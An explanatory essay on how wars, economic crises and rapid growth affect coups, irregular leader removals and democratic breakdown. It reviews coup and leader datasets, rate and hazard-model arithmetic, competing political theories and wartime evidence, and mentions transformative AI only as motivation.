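# Regime instability during wars, economic crises and rapid technological shocks

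## What counts as regime instability and how a conditional rate is worked out

Governments often lose power in ways their own rules do not provide for. Soldiers seize the capital, crowds drive a president abroad, an invading army installs a successor, or an elected leader stops holding elections that anyone else could win. Political scientists study these events as regime instability, and have long tried to work out how war, recession, financial collapse, food prices, epidemics and new technology affect their likelihood. A fast transition to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would have no close precedent, so these older shocks are the nearest evidence on how governments would fare.

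Testing whether a shock destabilises regimes requires a precise definition of instability and a fair comparison of how often it occurs with and without the shock, both of which are harder than they look. Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, surveyed statistical studies of economic crises and found them split almost evenly between those that found a destabilising effect and those that did not.

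### The outcomes and the main records

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which lasted three days, failed. They count the 1953 overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran because Iranians carried it out, though with CIA help, but exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the Tanzanian army drove him out. They also exclude popular uprisings, self-coups (in which a leader seizes extra powers) and mere plots, which governments have reason to invent. They built their list from 14 earlier ones and rejected about 800 of the 1,259 alleged coups they had to check individually, because the event did not fit the definition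 or they could not confirm it. The final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, or about seven and a half a year worldwide, of which 227 succeeded. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s.

Irregular removal is a broader category that covers any loss of office outside the accepted rules, whether through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or foreign force. The main dataset of leaders is Archigos. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza identify who really held power in each of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, and how each leader entered and left office. They categorize direct removal by another state separately, so a study of "irregular exits" using their data may or may not include invasions.

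Democratic breakdown is the end of rule through free and fair elections, whether by a coup or by the incumbent. Boix, Miller and Rosato, in *A Complete Data Set of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, classify 219 countries year by year as democracies or non-democracies. To count as a democracy, a country needs an executive that answers to voters or to a legislature, free and fair elections, and a vote for most adult men. The date of a breakdown can be a matter of judgement. Boix and colleagues place Venezuela's in 2005, in the middle of Hugo Chávez's rule, when an opposition boycott left parliament entirely to his allies and they voted him decree powers. In a rival dataset, Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland classify a ruler who wins a fair election and later abolishes competition as an autocrat from the start. The two datasets agree on 95.7% of the country-years they share, but a researcher looking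 for the shock that came before a breakdown could still search different years depending on which dataset they used.

Autocratization is a measurable decline in a country's democratic qualities, whether or not democracy ends. It often happens through executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office. The usual source is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) record an episode when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 add up to more than 0.1. By that test, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025. They included the United States, which lost its rank as a liberal democracy but is still classed as an electoral one, so it autocratized without a breakdown of democracy. Measurement error makes some countries hard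 to classify as democracies or autocracies. Nord and colleagues' best count is 87 democracies, but the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Tunisia shows how much these outcomes can differ. In November 1987 Zine Ben Ali deposed President Habib Bourguiba. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists this as a reshuffling coup, one that replaces the leader but leaves the regime in place. In January 2011 protesters drove out Ben Ali, and elites who had backed him a few weeks earlier helped to move the country toward democracy. Nord and colleagues list a self-coup under 2022 and now class Tunisia as an autocracy. A list of coups in Powell and Thyne's sense would include only the 1987 coup, a list of fallen leaders would include Bourguiba and Ben Ali, and a list of democratic breakdowns would include only the self-coup.

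In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, for choosing leaders and policies, above all the rule about which group the leaders come from. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Iran's regime ended when the Shah fell in 1979, and a quite different autocracy replaced it. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 ended the regime, and more than half of those endings brought in another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of the leadership changes therefore led to democracy. Of the 78 successful coups against autocrats between 1970 and 2006 in the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, 40 changed only the leader and 38 changed the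 regime. Democracies can also survive losing a leader by force, as the United States did in 1963.

Confusing these outcomes can produce a wrong answer. Przeworski and his coauthors once concluded that economic crises destabilize dictatorships less than democracies. Geddes and colleagues object that the data counted a dictatorship as ending only when a democracy replaced it. The result could show that crises did not make democratization more likely, but it would miss any crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another. Counting only coups also leaves out other kinds of regime change. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016, finds that coups and changes guided by incumbents are the most common ways for a regime to end.

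### From counts to rates

A base rate is how often an event happens per unit of time across all cases. The unit is usually the country-year (one country observed for one year) or the leader-year (one leader observed for one year). A conditional rate is the same rate calculated only for years when a stated condition holds. The numbers below are invented.

| | Country-years | Coups | Coups per country-year |
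|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Not in crisis | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |

The base rate is 1.4%, and the conditional rates are 3% in crisis years and 1% in other years. Dividing 3% by 1% gives a relative risk of 3. Subtracting gives a difference of 2 percentage points, or one extra coup for every 50 country-years of crisis.

Risk builds up over a long crisis. If the chance of a coup is 3% in each crisis year, the chance of getting through five such years without one is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 0.86. The chance of at least one coup is therefore about 14%, compared with about 5% over five ordinary years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year and that the years are independent, which is probably too simple for most crises.

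A relative risk means little without the baseline rate it multiplies. If a crisis triples the coup rate in a group of very stable countries from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, the increase amounts to one extra coup in 500 crisis years, and the chance of a coup over a five-year crisis is about 1.5%. The relative risk is also harder to estimate precisely when coups are rare. With 60 and 80 coups in the two rows of the table, its conventional 95% range runs from about 2.2 to 4.2, but with the 6 and 8 coups that rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would produce, it runs from barely above 1 to more than 8. Both ranges are too narrow in practice, because many years from the same country are not independent evidence.

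In the example, 97% of crisis years and about 86% of five-year crises pass without a coup. One government's survival through a slump is therefore weak evidence against the claim that crises triple the risk.

The risk of a coup in a crisis is also easy to confuse with the share of coups that fall in crises, which is 60 out of 140, or 43%. Someone who read only histories of coups might think the risk in a crisis was far higher than 3% a year. The share also depends on how common crises are. If half of all country-years were crisis years and the two rates stayed the same, 75% of coups would fall in crises, even though any given crisis would be no more dangerous. Looking only at famous cases can lead to the same mistake, because a conditional rate has to count the regimes that survived as well as those that fell. Krishnarajan sets the collapse of Weimar Germany in 1933, the Chilean coup of 1973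 and the fall of Ceaușescu in 1989 beside a long list of survivors, including Sweden, Britain and Czechoslovakia in the interwar slump, and Mobutu in Congo through a recession from 1975 to 1983.

The condition needs as firm a definition as the outcome, because its definition determines which row a country-year belongs in. Most of the studies Krishnarajan reviewed measured crisis by annual growth. He gives the example of an economy that shrinks by 10%, then 8%, then 6%. Its growth rate improves each year even though the people who live there keep getting poorer.

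### Hazard models, fixed effects and instrumental variables

This arithmetic does not show that crises cause coups. If crises caused the whole gap in the table, they would account for 40 of the 60 crisis coups, because 2,000 country-years at the ordinary rate of 1% would have produced 20 anyway. But the gap might have other causes. Goemans and colleagues report a relative risk of similar size in real data, where leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. That could be because seizing office by force weakens a ruler, or because leaders in some countries tend to both gain and lose power irregularly.

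Researchers cannot settle such questions by experiment, because they cannot impose depressions on countries at random. They have to rely on historical evidence, which raises the problem of endogeneity. The outcome may affect its supposed cause, as when fear of a coup scares off investors, or a third factor may affect both. Researchers use several statistical methods to reduce the risk of error.

In a hazard model, the hazard is the chance that a leader or regime falls in the next period, given that it has survived so far. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly figure for regimes at about 13% in military dictatorships and 2% in monarchies. If those hazards held steady, half of all military regimes would fall within five years, while half of all monarchies would still stand after 34. But hazards can change over time, and leaders' time in office varies widely. In Archigos the median is 729 days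 and the mean is more than twice that, because a few rulers last for decades. A hazard model estimates how the risk changes with time in office, and then by what factor a crisis multiplies it among leaders who have lasted equally long. If newcomers are fragile and crises bring in many of them, their fragility would look like an effect of the crisis in the simple table, but not in the hazard model. The method also uses data on rulers who were still in power when the records stop. A leader in the tenth year of rule at that point counts as ten years of survival, with the ending unknown.

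Fixed effects control for lasting differences between countries. Argentina had an economic crisis and a regime breakdown in 1983, and Sweden had neither, but as Krishnarajan points out, the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the crisis. Such differences could account for the entire association in the invented table. Suppose that fragile countries supply 3,500 of its country-years and have a coup rate of 4% every year, with or without a crisis, while stable countries never have coups. If 1,500 of the fragile countries' years are crisis years, they have 60 coups in crises and 80 outside them. The stable countries supply the other 500 crisis years and 6,000 calm ones. The numbers in the table are unchanged and the relative risk is still 3, even though crises have no effect in any country.

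With country fixed effects, researchers compare each country only with itself over time, such as Argentina in crisis with Argentina out of crisis. In the example just given, the effect would vanish, as it should. Geography, colonial history and anything else that stays constant within a country drop out of the comparison. Researchers often add year fixed effects, which remove shocks that hit every country at once, such as a world war. Country fixed effects discard all the information in the differences between countries, so researchers need long records in which the same country passes in and out of crisis. Fixed effects also don't help with things that change inside a country. If a government ruins the economy and alienates its own supporters in the same year, the crisis will still appear to have caused the instability.

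Researchers address that problem with an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that pushes the suspected cause up or down for reasons unrelated to the country's own politics. Krishnarajan uses the average state of the world economy. He first estimates how much of each country's crisis the world economy predicts, then tests whether that predicted part is associated with the fall of regimes. Argentina's troubles in 1983, for example, came partly from the military government's policies, partly from political turmoil and partly from foreign investors who suddenly pulled out their money. His method excludes the part that the military government brought on itself.

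The instrument has to move the cause strongly, which researchers can check in the data. It also has to affect the outcome only through that cause, an assumption called the exclusion restriction, which researchers defend largely by argument. If a world slump also led a foreign patron to stop arming a friendly dictator, the loss of weapons would add to the dictator's risk, and the method would wrongly attribute that added risk to the recession at home. Even a sound instrument can be used to estimate only the effect of the kind of crisis it produces. An estimate based on slumps that arrive from abroad may be a poor guide to slumps that a government causes itself, which its citizens may be less willing to forgive.

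## Why a shock might topple a government or entrench it

A recession gives people less to lose from political upheaval, but it can also leave less worth seizing. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models how would-be plotters weigh these two effects.

### The cost of a coup

Their imaginary society has a rich elite and a poor majority. In a democracy the majority sets the taxes and redistributes the proceeds, so the elite would gain by taking power back. But a coup causes turmoil, which destroys a fixed share of everyone's income in the year it happens. The elite will mount one only if

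taxes escaped this year + taxes escaped in later years > share of income destroyed × this year's income.

A recession lowers the cost of a coup, which depends only on current income. It leaves the prize almost as large as before, because most of the prize lies in the future, when the economy will usually be back to normal.

Suppose income is 100, and a coup would win its plotters 15 but destroy 20% of income. The coup would cost 20, so it does not pay. If income falls to 60 for a year, the cost drops to 12 while the prize stays at about 15, and the coup pays. If income falls to 60 permanently, there is also less to tax in every later year, so the prize shrinks to 9 and the coup again does not pay. A temporary fall has to take income below 75 to make a coup worthwhile, so a mild recession is not enough. The original model contains only temporary recessions. The permanent fall extends its logic,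 and the political scientist Nam Kyu Kim later tested the difference between short and lasting shocks.

The majority can try to prevent a coup by cutting the elite's taxes. If this year's tax accounts for 4 of the 15 that the elite would gain from a coup, dropping it reduces their gain to 11, which is less than the coup's cost of 12, and democracy survives. If this year's tax is only 2, dropping it still leaves them 13 to gain, and they carry out the coup. A promise of low taxes in later years would prevent this if the elite believed it, but they don't, because the threat of a coup will fade when the economy recovers, and the majority can then raise taxes again.

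In a dictatorship, the poor can threaten revolution, and they also have the least to lose from one in a recession. They know that any handouts they win will stop when the recession ends. If handouts aren't enough, the elite can extend the vote, which gives the poor control over future taxes. A recession can therefore lead to democracy as well as end it. In the model, very unequal societies, where a democratic majority wants the highest taxes, switch back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Argentina, which had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976 and returned to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983. More equal societies in the model stay democratic through the same recessions. The model also implies that frequent recessions can make each one less dangerous, because a recurring threat of revolution makes promises of future concessions easier to believe.

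If the model is right, an average effect of recessions across all countries would mix places where recessions matter a lot with places where they hardly matter. That could be one reason the studies Krishnarajan reviewed disagree. The model leaves out dictatorships that rule against the rich, such as socialist ones. It also assumes that people who join a coup or revolution receive a private reward, as landowners did when they got their land back after the Chilean coup of 1973. Without such a reward, each person would be better off staying home and letting others take the risk.

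### Paying supporters

Selectorate theory focuses on private rewards. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) divide a population into the selectorate, who have some say in who rules, and everyone else. To stay in office, the ruler needs the support of a winning coalition drawn from the selectorate. When the coalition is small, the ruler can keep its support with private goods such as contracts and well-paid posts. When it is large, as in a democracy, private goods would have to be split among too many people, so public goods that benefit everyone become the better way to spend money.

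Small coalitions can be very loyal. A ruler might need 1,000 backers out of 100,000 eligible people. A backer who helps a rival take power might hope for a bigger reward, but the rival can replace old allies once in office. If the rival chose the new coalition at random, the backer would have a 1% chance of a place in it. Staying loyal is the better choice as long as the ruler seems likely to last and keep rewarding backers.

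A crisis reduces a ruler's revenue and makes backers doubt that the ruler will survive. Those doubts can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect the ruler to fall start looking for their next patron and stop taking risks for the current one. A ruler's serious illness can have the same effect even without economic trouble.

Contrary to the coup model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect an economic shock to raise the risk of a mass uprising but to have only a modest effect on the risk of a coup. They also expect rulers to act before either happens. A ruler who fears an uprising will widen the ruling coalition and liberalize, while one who fears a coup will purge insiders and become more autocratic. To test this, they estimated each ruler's risk of revolt and coup from economic conditions, the leader's health and experience, and existing institutions. These estimates predicted later changes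 in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did.

If rulers often head off coups in this way, a count of coups in recession years will understate the danger, because some of the effect of a crisis would appear as autocratization or reform instead.

The theory also suggests that long slumps are more dangerous to a ruler than short ones, since a ruler can often borrow to get through one bad year but not ten. Krishnarajan found that persistent slumps and inflation crises destabilized regimes more than sudden shocks did, and that income from natural resources helped autocrats survive. These findings fit selectorate theory better than the coup arithmetic, but they do not refute the coup arithmetic, because even a five-year slump is temporary to an elite that expects to benefit from its gains for decades.

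### Hidden discontent and sudden revolt

In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that such mistakes are common because people who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran called preference falsification.

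In his model, each person chooses which side to support in public. The rewards for supporting a side grow with its size, but supporting a side one privately opposes is unpleasant, especially for people with strong convictions. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone. Each person therefore has a threshold, the size the opposition must reach before joining it becomes the better choice.

Whether a protest spreads can depend heavily on one person. In a group of ten, for example, each person might join only after seeing a certain number of others protest. In ordinary times those numbers are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and nobody protests. If the police beat up one of the two boldest people, who then stops caring about the risk, that person starts protesting but nobody joins.

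Suppose a recession lowers every number by one, to 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The streets are still empty because nobody will go first. But if one of the two boldest people becomes willing to protest alone, the other joins, then the person who needed to see two, then the one who needed three, until all ten are out. An observer watching only the streets would have seen no change before the day of the revolt.

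Kuran concluded that growing discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. Something also has to change people's beliefs about the opposition's strength, or the rewards and punishments for joining it. Foreign money for the opposition, a split in the ruling class or a defeat in war could do this. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he later applied the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Researchers have also used related models for much smaller events, including audience booing and failed share offerings, according to Macy and Evtushenko.

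The theory is hard to refute, because nobody can observe hidden preferences beforehand, and once a regime has fallen many people have reason to say they always opposed it. If the theory is right, a recession might make a revolt possible years before anything triggers it, and a statistical study covering only the year after the recession would miss the connection.

### How a crisis can protect a ruler

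Some shocks may instead help governments stay in power. People often rally behind their leaders when an outside enemy threatens the country. Gallup put George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at 90% less than two weeks later. Such support usually fades, but a few months of it may be enough to keep a leader in power.

War can also make a coup harder, because units at the front are far from the presidential palace and officers fighting a foreign enemy have less time to plot. But war gives generals more troops and prestige, and a losing war gives them a grievance. The Russian army did not save the Tsar in the revolution of February 1917, although many observers had believed it would stay loyal despite its enormous losses.

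Emergency powers work more directly, by making opposition more dangerous. They can let a government ban gatherings, censor newspapers and detain people without trial. In the example of the ten protesters, a ban that raised every threshold by one would cancel the effect of the recession, and the lone protester would again have no followers. An elected leader can also use an emergency to postpone a vote or rule by decree, so the same measure may both prevent a coup and weaken democracy.

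### Growth as the danger

Unlike these theories, which all treat bad times as the threat, an older tradition holds that good times can be just as dangerous. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that France had grown richer in the decades before 1789, and that discontent was greatest in the regions that had improved most. Louis XVI regarded the middle class as his strongest support, yet it became the main force behind the revolution.

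Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, turned this into a general argument at a time when many American officials believed that growth would keep poor countries stable. Rapid growth makes some people rich without giving them matching status or political power, and it leaves others worse off. It weakens the families, guilds and castes that tied people to the social order, and it draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily. An economic crash can uproot people too, so the argument applies to rapid decline as well as rapid growth.

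Growth can even make most people poorer. If five households earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, their average income is 40. If growth changes those incomes to 8, 15, 24, 43 and 160, the average rises to 50, but the three poorest households earn less than before. Inflation can add to these losses when prices rise faster than wages.

Olson's evidence for this was a set of cases, including Cuba before Castro and Russia under the last Tsar. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (The American Interest, 2006), an essay on Olson's article, finds the argument at least half right but some of the evidence silly. For example, Olson had counted the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections. The essay also points out that West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and became more stable, which it attributes to the clear rules the Allies had imposed.

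Olson expected his thesis to fit poor, traditional societies best and countries such as the United States and Australia least. He also left out palace coups, which he thought depended on events inside the army rather than on the economy. A study that found no link between growth and coups would therefore not contradict his claim about revolutions.

*Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington, 1968) covers coups and emphasizes institutions. Huntington argues that education, cities and mass media bring new groups into politics, and that disorder follows if parties, courts and legislatures develop more slowly than the demands on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes the book as a challenge to the belief that economic, political and social progress all go together. On this view, the same growth rate could be harmless in one country and destabilizing in another, depending on whether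 institutions keep pace with social change. Data on growth spurts in many countries now allow a better test of this than a handful of revolutions.

In 1962, the American political scientist James C. Davies argued that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, a pattern known as the J-curve. Suppose incomes grow by 5% a year for ten years, from 100 to 163. People expect 171 the next year, but a recession cuts their income by 10%, to 147. They are still much richer than a decade earlier, but they have 14% less than they expected. In a stagnant country, where people expected no growth, the same recession would leave them only 10% below what they expected.

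Olson thought Davies's view need not conflict with his own, since Davies was explaining the timing of revolutions and Olson was explaining their causes. Kuran was more critical, arguing that discontent does not automatically lead to action. He cited a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### What each theory predicts

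A single revolution rarely shows which theory is right. By 1917 Russia had grown rapidly for years, its economy was under strain and its army was losing a war, so nearly every theory can explain its revolution. Cases where the theories make different predictions are more useful. A brief recession after decades of stagnation should encourage a coup if plotters act when they have less to lose, but it should do much less if the J-curve is right. A long boom with no reversal should be dangerous only if growth itself is destabilizing.

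The table gives the expected effect on the risk that a government falls: + means higher, − lower, 0 little change and ± either direction. Several entries are inferences, especially for windfalls and war, which some of these theories barely cover. Comparing a coup's gains and losses, for example, implies that a brief windfall increases the losses if it raises household incomes, but increases the gains if it goes to the treasury.

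| Theory | Short slump | Lasting slump | Windfall | War | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard times make coups and revolts cheaper | + | 0 | − if households get it, + if the state does | ± | − if brief |
| Rulers must pay their supporters | +, mainly revolt | + | − | + if it drains revenue | − |
| People hide their discontent | 0 without a trigger | 0 without a trigger | − if it pays for rewards | + if the ruler is losing | ± |
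| Crises protect rulers | − if it brings emergency powers | − while those powers last | 0 | − | 0 |
| Rapid growth destabilizes | + if steep | + if steep | + | no clear prediction | + |
| Revolt follows growth cut short | + after long growth | + at first | − until it ends | + if it ends a long boom | − until it ends |

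## Leader and coup records in wartime

The theories disagree about war more than about most other shocks. The records suggest that this is because war's effect depends heavily on whether the ruler loses and whether the enemy is another state or a rebel army at home. Leaders who lose wars against other states often lose power within a year. A long war against another state makes coups less likely while it continues, but a civil war makes coup attempts more common.

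### After a victory, a defeat or a draw

*Leaders and International Conflict* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) tracks the world's leaders from 1919 to 2003, recording how wars and lesser international crises ended and what happened to each leader afterwards. The table gives the counts for the first year after a conflict. The last column is the share of leaders who suffered exile, prison or a violent death.

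| Outcome | Leaders | Still in office | Natural death | Left safely | Exile | Prison | Killed | Share punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War lost | 49 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 39% |
| War drawn | 55 | 49 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| War won | 45 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| Crisis lost | 127 | 103 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| Crisis drawn | 189 | 168 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
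| Crisis won | 152 | 133 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3% |

Of the 49 leaders who lost a war, 24 were out of office within a year, and 19 of those had gone into exile or to prison. For comparison with peacetime, *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) counts 478 irregular removals in 10,938 leader-years over the same period. About 80% of the leaders who left irregularly suffered exile, prison or death within a year, against 8% of those who left by the rules. These figures imply that leaders with no recent conflict suffered one of these outcomes at a rate of about 4% per leader-year. The rate for leaders who lost a war was roughly nine times as high.

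The danger also passed quickly. Chiozza and Goemans count 25 leaders in the second year after a defeat. One went into exile and none went to prison or died violently, which puts the rate at 4%, the same as the ordinary rate.

All this evidence comes from a small number of leaders. With 49 defeats, the conventional 95% range for the share of leaders punished is about 26% to 53%. The figure for winners depends on three leaders, and its range is 2% to 18%. No leader suffered exile, prison or death in the year after a drawn war, but if the true risk were the ordinary 4%, a group of 55 leaders would still have no such cases about one time in ten. The counts are therefore enough to show that defeat is dangerous, but not that a win or a draw makes a leader safer than peace does. Several countries can also lose the same war, as in 1945, so 49 defeats provide less information than 49 separate wars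 would.

Foreign armies removed some defeated leaders, such as Idi Amin in Uganda. Goemans attributes 43 of the 478 irregular removals to foreign forces. These cases are not evidence of whether defeat turns a country's own army or public against its ruler. If foreign armies removed ten of the 19 punished leaders, a purely illustrative number, then excluding those ten would still leave 9 of 39 defeated leaders, or 23%, who suffered exile or prison. That is more than five times the peacetime rate, so removals by foreign armies probably don't explain the whole effect. An earlier study, *War and the Fate of Regimes* by Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), also found that defeat made violent overthrow from within more likely.

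Goemans gives several reasons why officers might turn on a ruler who has lost a war. Armies often reorganize after a defeat, which can end the careers of commanders who did badly, and the victors often demand limits on the loser's troops and weapons. A coup can block the reforms or overturn the treaty. A coup is also easier after a defeat because everyone can see that the leader has failed and can guess that others have noticed too, so plotters can expect more support and less resistance. This resembles Kuran's account of revolt, in which people join once they believe enough others will.

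Bolivia and Greece are two of Goemans's examples. Bolivian officers arrested President Daniel Salamanca in 1934, late in the Chaco War, which Bolivia was losing to Paraguay, and the army deposed his successor, José Luis Tejada Sorzano, in 1936. In Greece, a military revolt forced out King Constantine in 1922 after a disastrous war with Turkey, and the new rulers had several of his ministers shot.

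Winning a war does not reliably keep a leader in office. Winston Churchill in Britain, Bülent Ecevit in Turkey and George H. W. Bush in the United States all lost office at elections after winning wars. Voters were more concerned with other issues, mainly the economy.

### Separating elections from coups

A study that measures only how long leaders stay in office can miss the danger that defeat in war poses to them. In a hypothetical year, ten of 100 leaders at peace lose elections and four are removed by force. Of another 100 who have just lost a war, four lose elections and ten are removed by force. Fourteen leave office in each group, so defeat appears to have no effect, although it has more than doubled the number removed by force, who risk prison or worse.

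To avoid this mistake, Chiozza and Goemans use a competing-risks model, which estimates one hazard for regular removal and another for forcible removal. Each has the same form:

hazard after *t* days in office = baseline hazard at *t* × country factor × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The baseline is the usual risk for leaders who have lasted that long. The country factor accounts for countries that lose leaders unusually often for reasons the data do not capture. Each *x* describes the leader's situation, such as having just lost a war, and each *b* gives the size of its effect. A *b* of zero leaves the hazard unchanged, while a *b* of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

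When the model estimates the risk of forcible removal, it ends a leader's record on the day they lose an election, just as it ends the records of leaders still in power on the last day of the data.

The method makes the strong assumption that the two risks are independent. A president who is about to lose an election may face an unusually low coup risk, because generals who expect the loss have little reason to risk a coup. Chiozza and Goemans ran two standard tests of independence. The first rarely rejected it. The second splits the data at random, so its result can change from run to run. It did not reject independence for all leaders taken together, but it did in about four in ten runs overall, mostly in subgroups. Every type of regime had at least one of these rejections, so the results for separate regimes are less reliable than the overall ones.

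Across all leaders, losing a war multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 18, with a 95% range from 10 to 35. Losing a lesser crisis multiplied it by about 4. Losing a war had no clear effect on removal by regular means, and losing a crisis, if anything, made it somewhat less likely.

The multiplier of 18 is larger than the ninefold difference in the raw counts partly because a hazard, unlike a raw count, applies only to leaders still in office, and that group shrinks quickly after a defeat. Losing 39% of a group over a year corresponds to a steady hazard of 0.49, about 12 times a hazard of 0.04, which is within the model's range.

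Defeat multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 16 whether a country's economy was growing or shrinking. This suggests that defeat does not topple leaders mainly by ruining the economy, because the multiplier would then probably differ between the two. Defeat can still raise the absolute risk of removal more in a recession, because the multiplier applies to whatever risk the ruler already faced.

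The risk of losing office also depended on how a leader came to be in the conflict. Leaders who had started one had a hazard of forcible removal about 70% lower than at peace, and a hazard of regular removal about 45% lower. The hazard of forcible removal was about 40% higher than at peace both for leaders whose countries were attacked and for those who inherited a conflict from a predecessor, but both differences could be due to chance. Leaders who inherited a conflict also had a hazard of regular removal a little over 50% higher than at peace.

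These effects multiply with the effect of the war's outcome. A leader who starts a war and loses it within the year has a hazard of forcible removal about five times the peacetime level (0.3 × 18). For a leader who was attacked and lost, the same calculation gives about 27 times, although the part due to the attack is uncertain. Goemans suggests that aggressors do better because leaders who choose when to fight can send likely plotters to the front, but secure leaders may also be more willing to start wars.

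### Which rulers pay for a defeat

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether defeat is more dangerous for democratic leaders or for autocrats. Elected leaders have to face voters who can see the result. Autocrats may be able to suppress complaints, but if they lose power, they are more likely to lose their liberty or life too. Debs and Goemans argued in 2010 that this makes the outcome of a war matter more to autocrats.

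The estimates by regime do not settle the question. Defeat multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 39 in autocracies, 12 in mixed regimes (those between autocracy and democracy), 43 in parliamentary democracies and 17 in presidential ones. But the range for parliamentary democracies runs from about 3 to more than 500, and for presidential democracies from barely above 1 to more than 270. Some of the democratic cases may also come from 1940, when German invasions drove several elected governments into exile.

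Such ranges arise because some combinations rarely or never occur. For example, no leader who won a war during a period of economic growth was forcibly removed, so an ordinary hazard model would estimate that such leaders faced no risk of removal. Chiozza and Goemans point to an earlier study in which a similar gap in the data produced an estimated risk of about 71,000. For the affected groups, including the democracies, they used a method that pulls extreme estimates back toward zero, which keeps the estimates believable but does not supply the missing cases.

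Goemans calculated the chance of irregular removal for leaders who had themselves come to power irregularly. In a mixed regime, such a leader had a 15% chance of irregular removal in the first year if the country stayed at peace, and 37% if the leader started a war and lost it. Over five years, the figures were 33% and 62%. For a president in a democracy, the first-year risk rose from 6% to 15%. Defeat more than doubled the first-year risk in both kinds of regime, but the peacetime risk was already much higher in the mixed regime.

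Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that the contrast between democracy and autocracy is too crude. They ask whether people hold the leader responsible for the war and whether anyone can remove that leader. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, called the responsible leaders "culpable", a group that includes anyone in power when the war began. Croco and Weeks found that the war's outcome affected how long culpable leaders lasted in democracies and in autocracies whose institutions made them vulnerable to removal. The outcome did not affect how long less vulnerable autocrats lasted, whether or not they were culpable.

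General Leopoldo Galtieri, who ordered Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, ruled with a junta of other officers, and they forced him out within days of the surrender to Britain. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost just as clearly, but he stayed in power for another 12 years, until a foreign invasion ended his rule. Iraq had no junta that could vote him out, and he had spent years removing rivals from the army and the ruling party.

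This account also explains why the average effect of defeat can be large even though half of the defeated leaders in the records were still in office a year later. Defeat gives people a reason to remove the ruler, but they do not always have the means to do it.

### Coups during civil wars

In civil wars, leaders face the risk of a coup well before either side has won or lost. Bell and Sudduth (2015), in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, found that about one in four coup attempts took place during a civil war. An attempt was about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, according to Sudduth (2021), in *Who Punishes the Leader?*, which draws on the same analysis.

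The two figures are compatible because most country-years are peaceful. If about 15% of country-years fall in civil wars, an 82% higher rate of attempts in those years means they account for about a quarter of all attempts.

Civil war raises the chance of a coup attempt in a given year by 82%. This is much smaller than the effect of losing a war, but civil wars can last for many years. If a country has a 2% chance of a coup attempt in a peaceful year, the chance in a year of civil war would be about 3.6%. The chance of at least one attempt over ten years would be about 31% in civil war, compared with 18% in peace.

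Bell and Sudduth also found that wartime attempts succeeded significantly less often. A leader's risk of losing power to a coup therefore rises by less than 82%, and could in principle fall. About half of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's records succeeded. If that were the peacetime success rate, successful coups would still be more frequent in wartime unless fewer than about 27% of wartime attempts succeeded.

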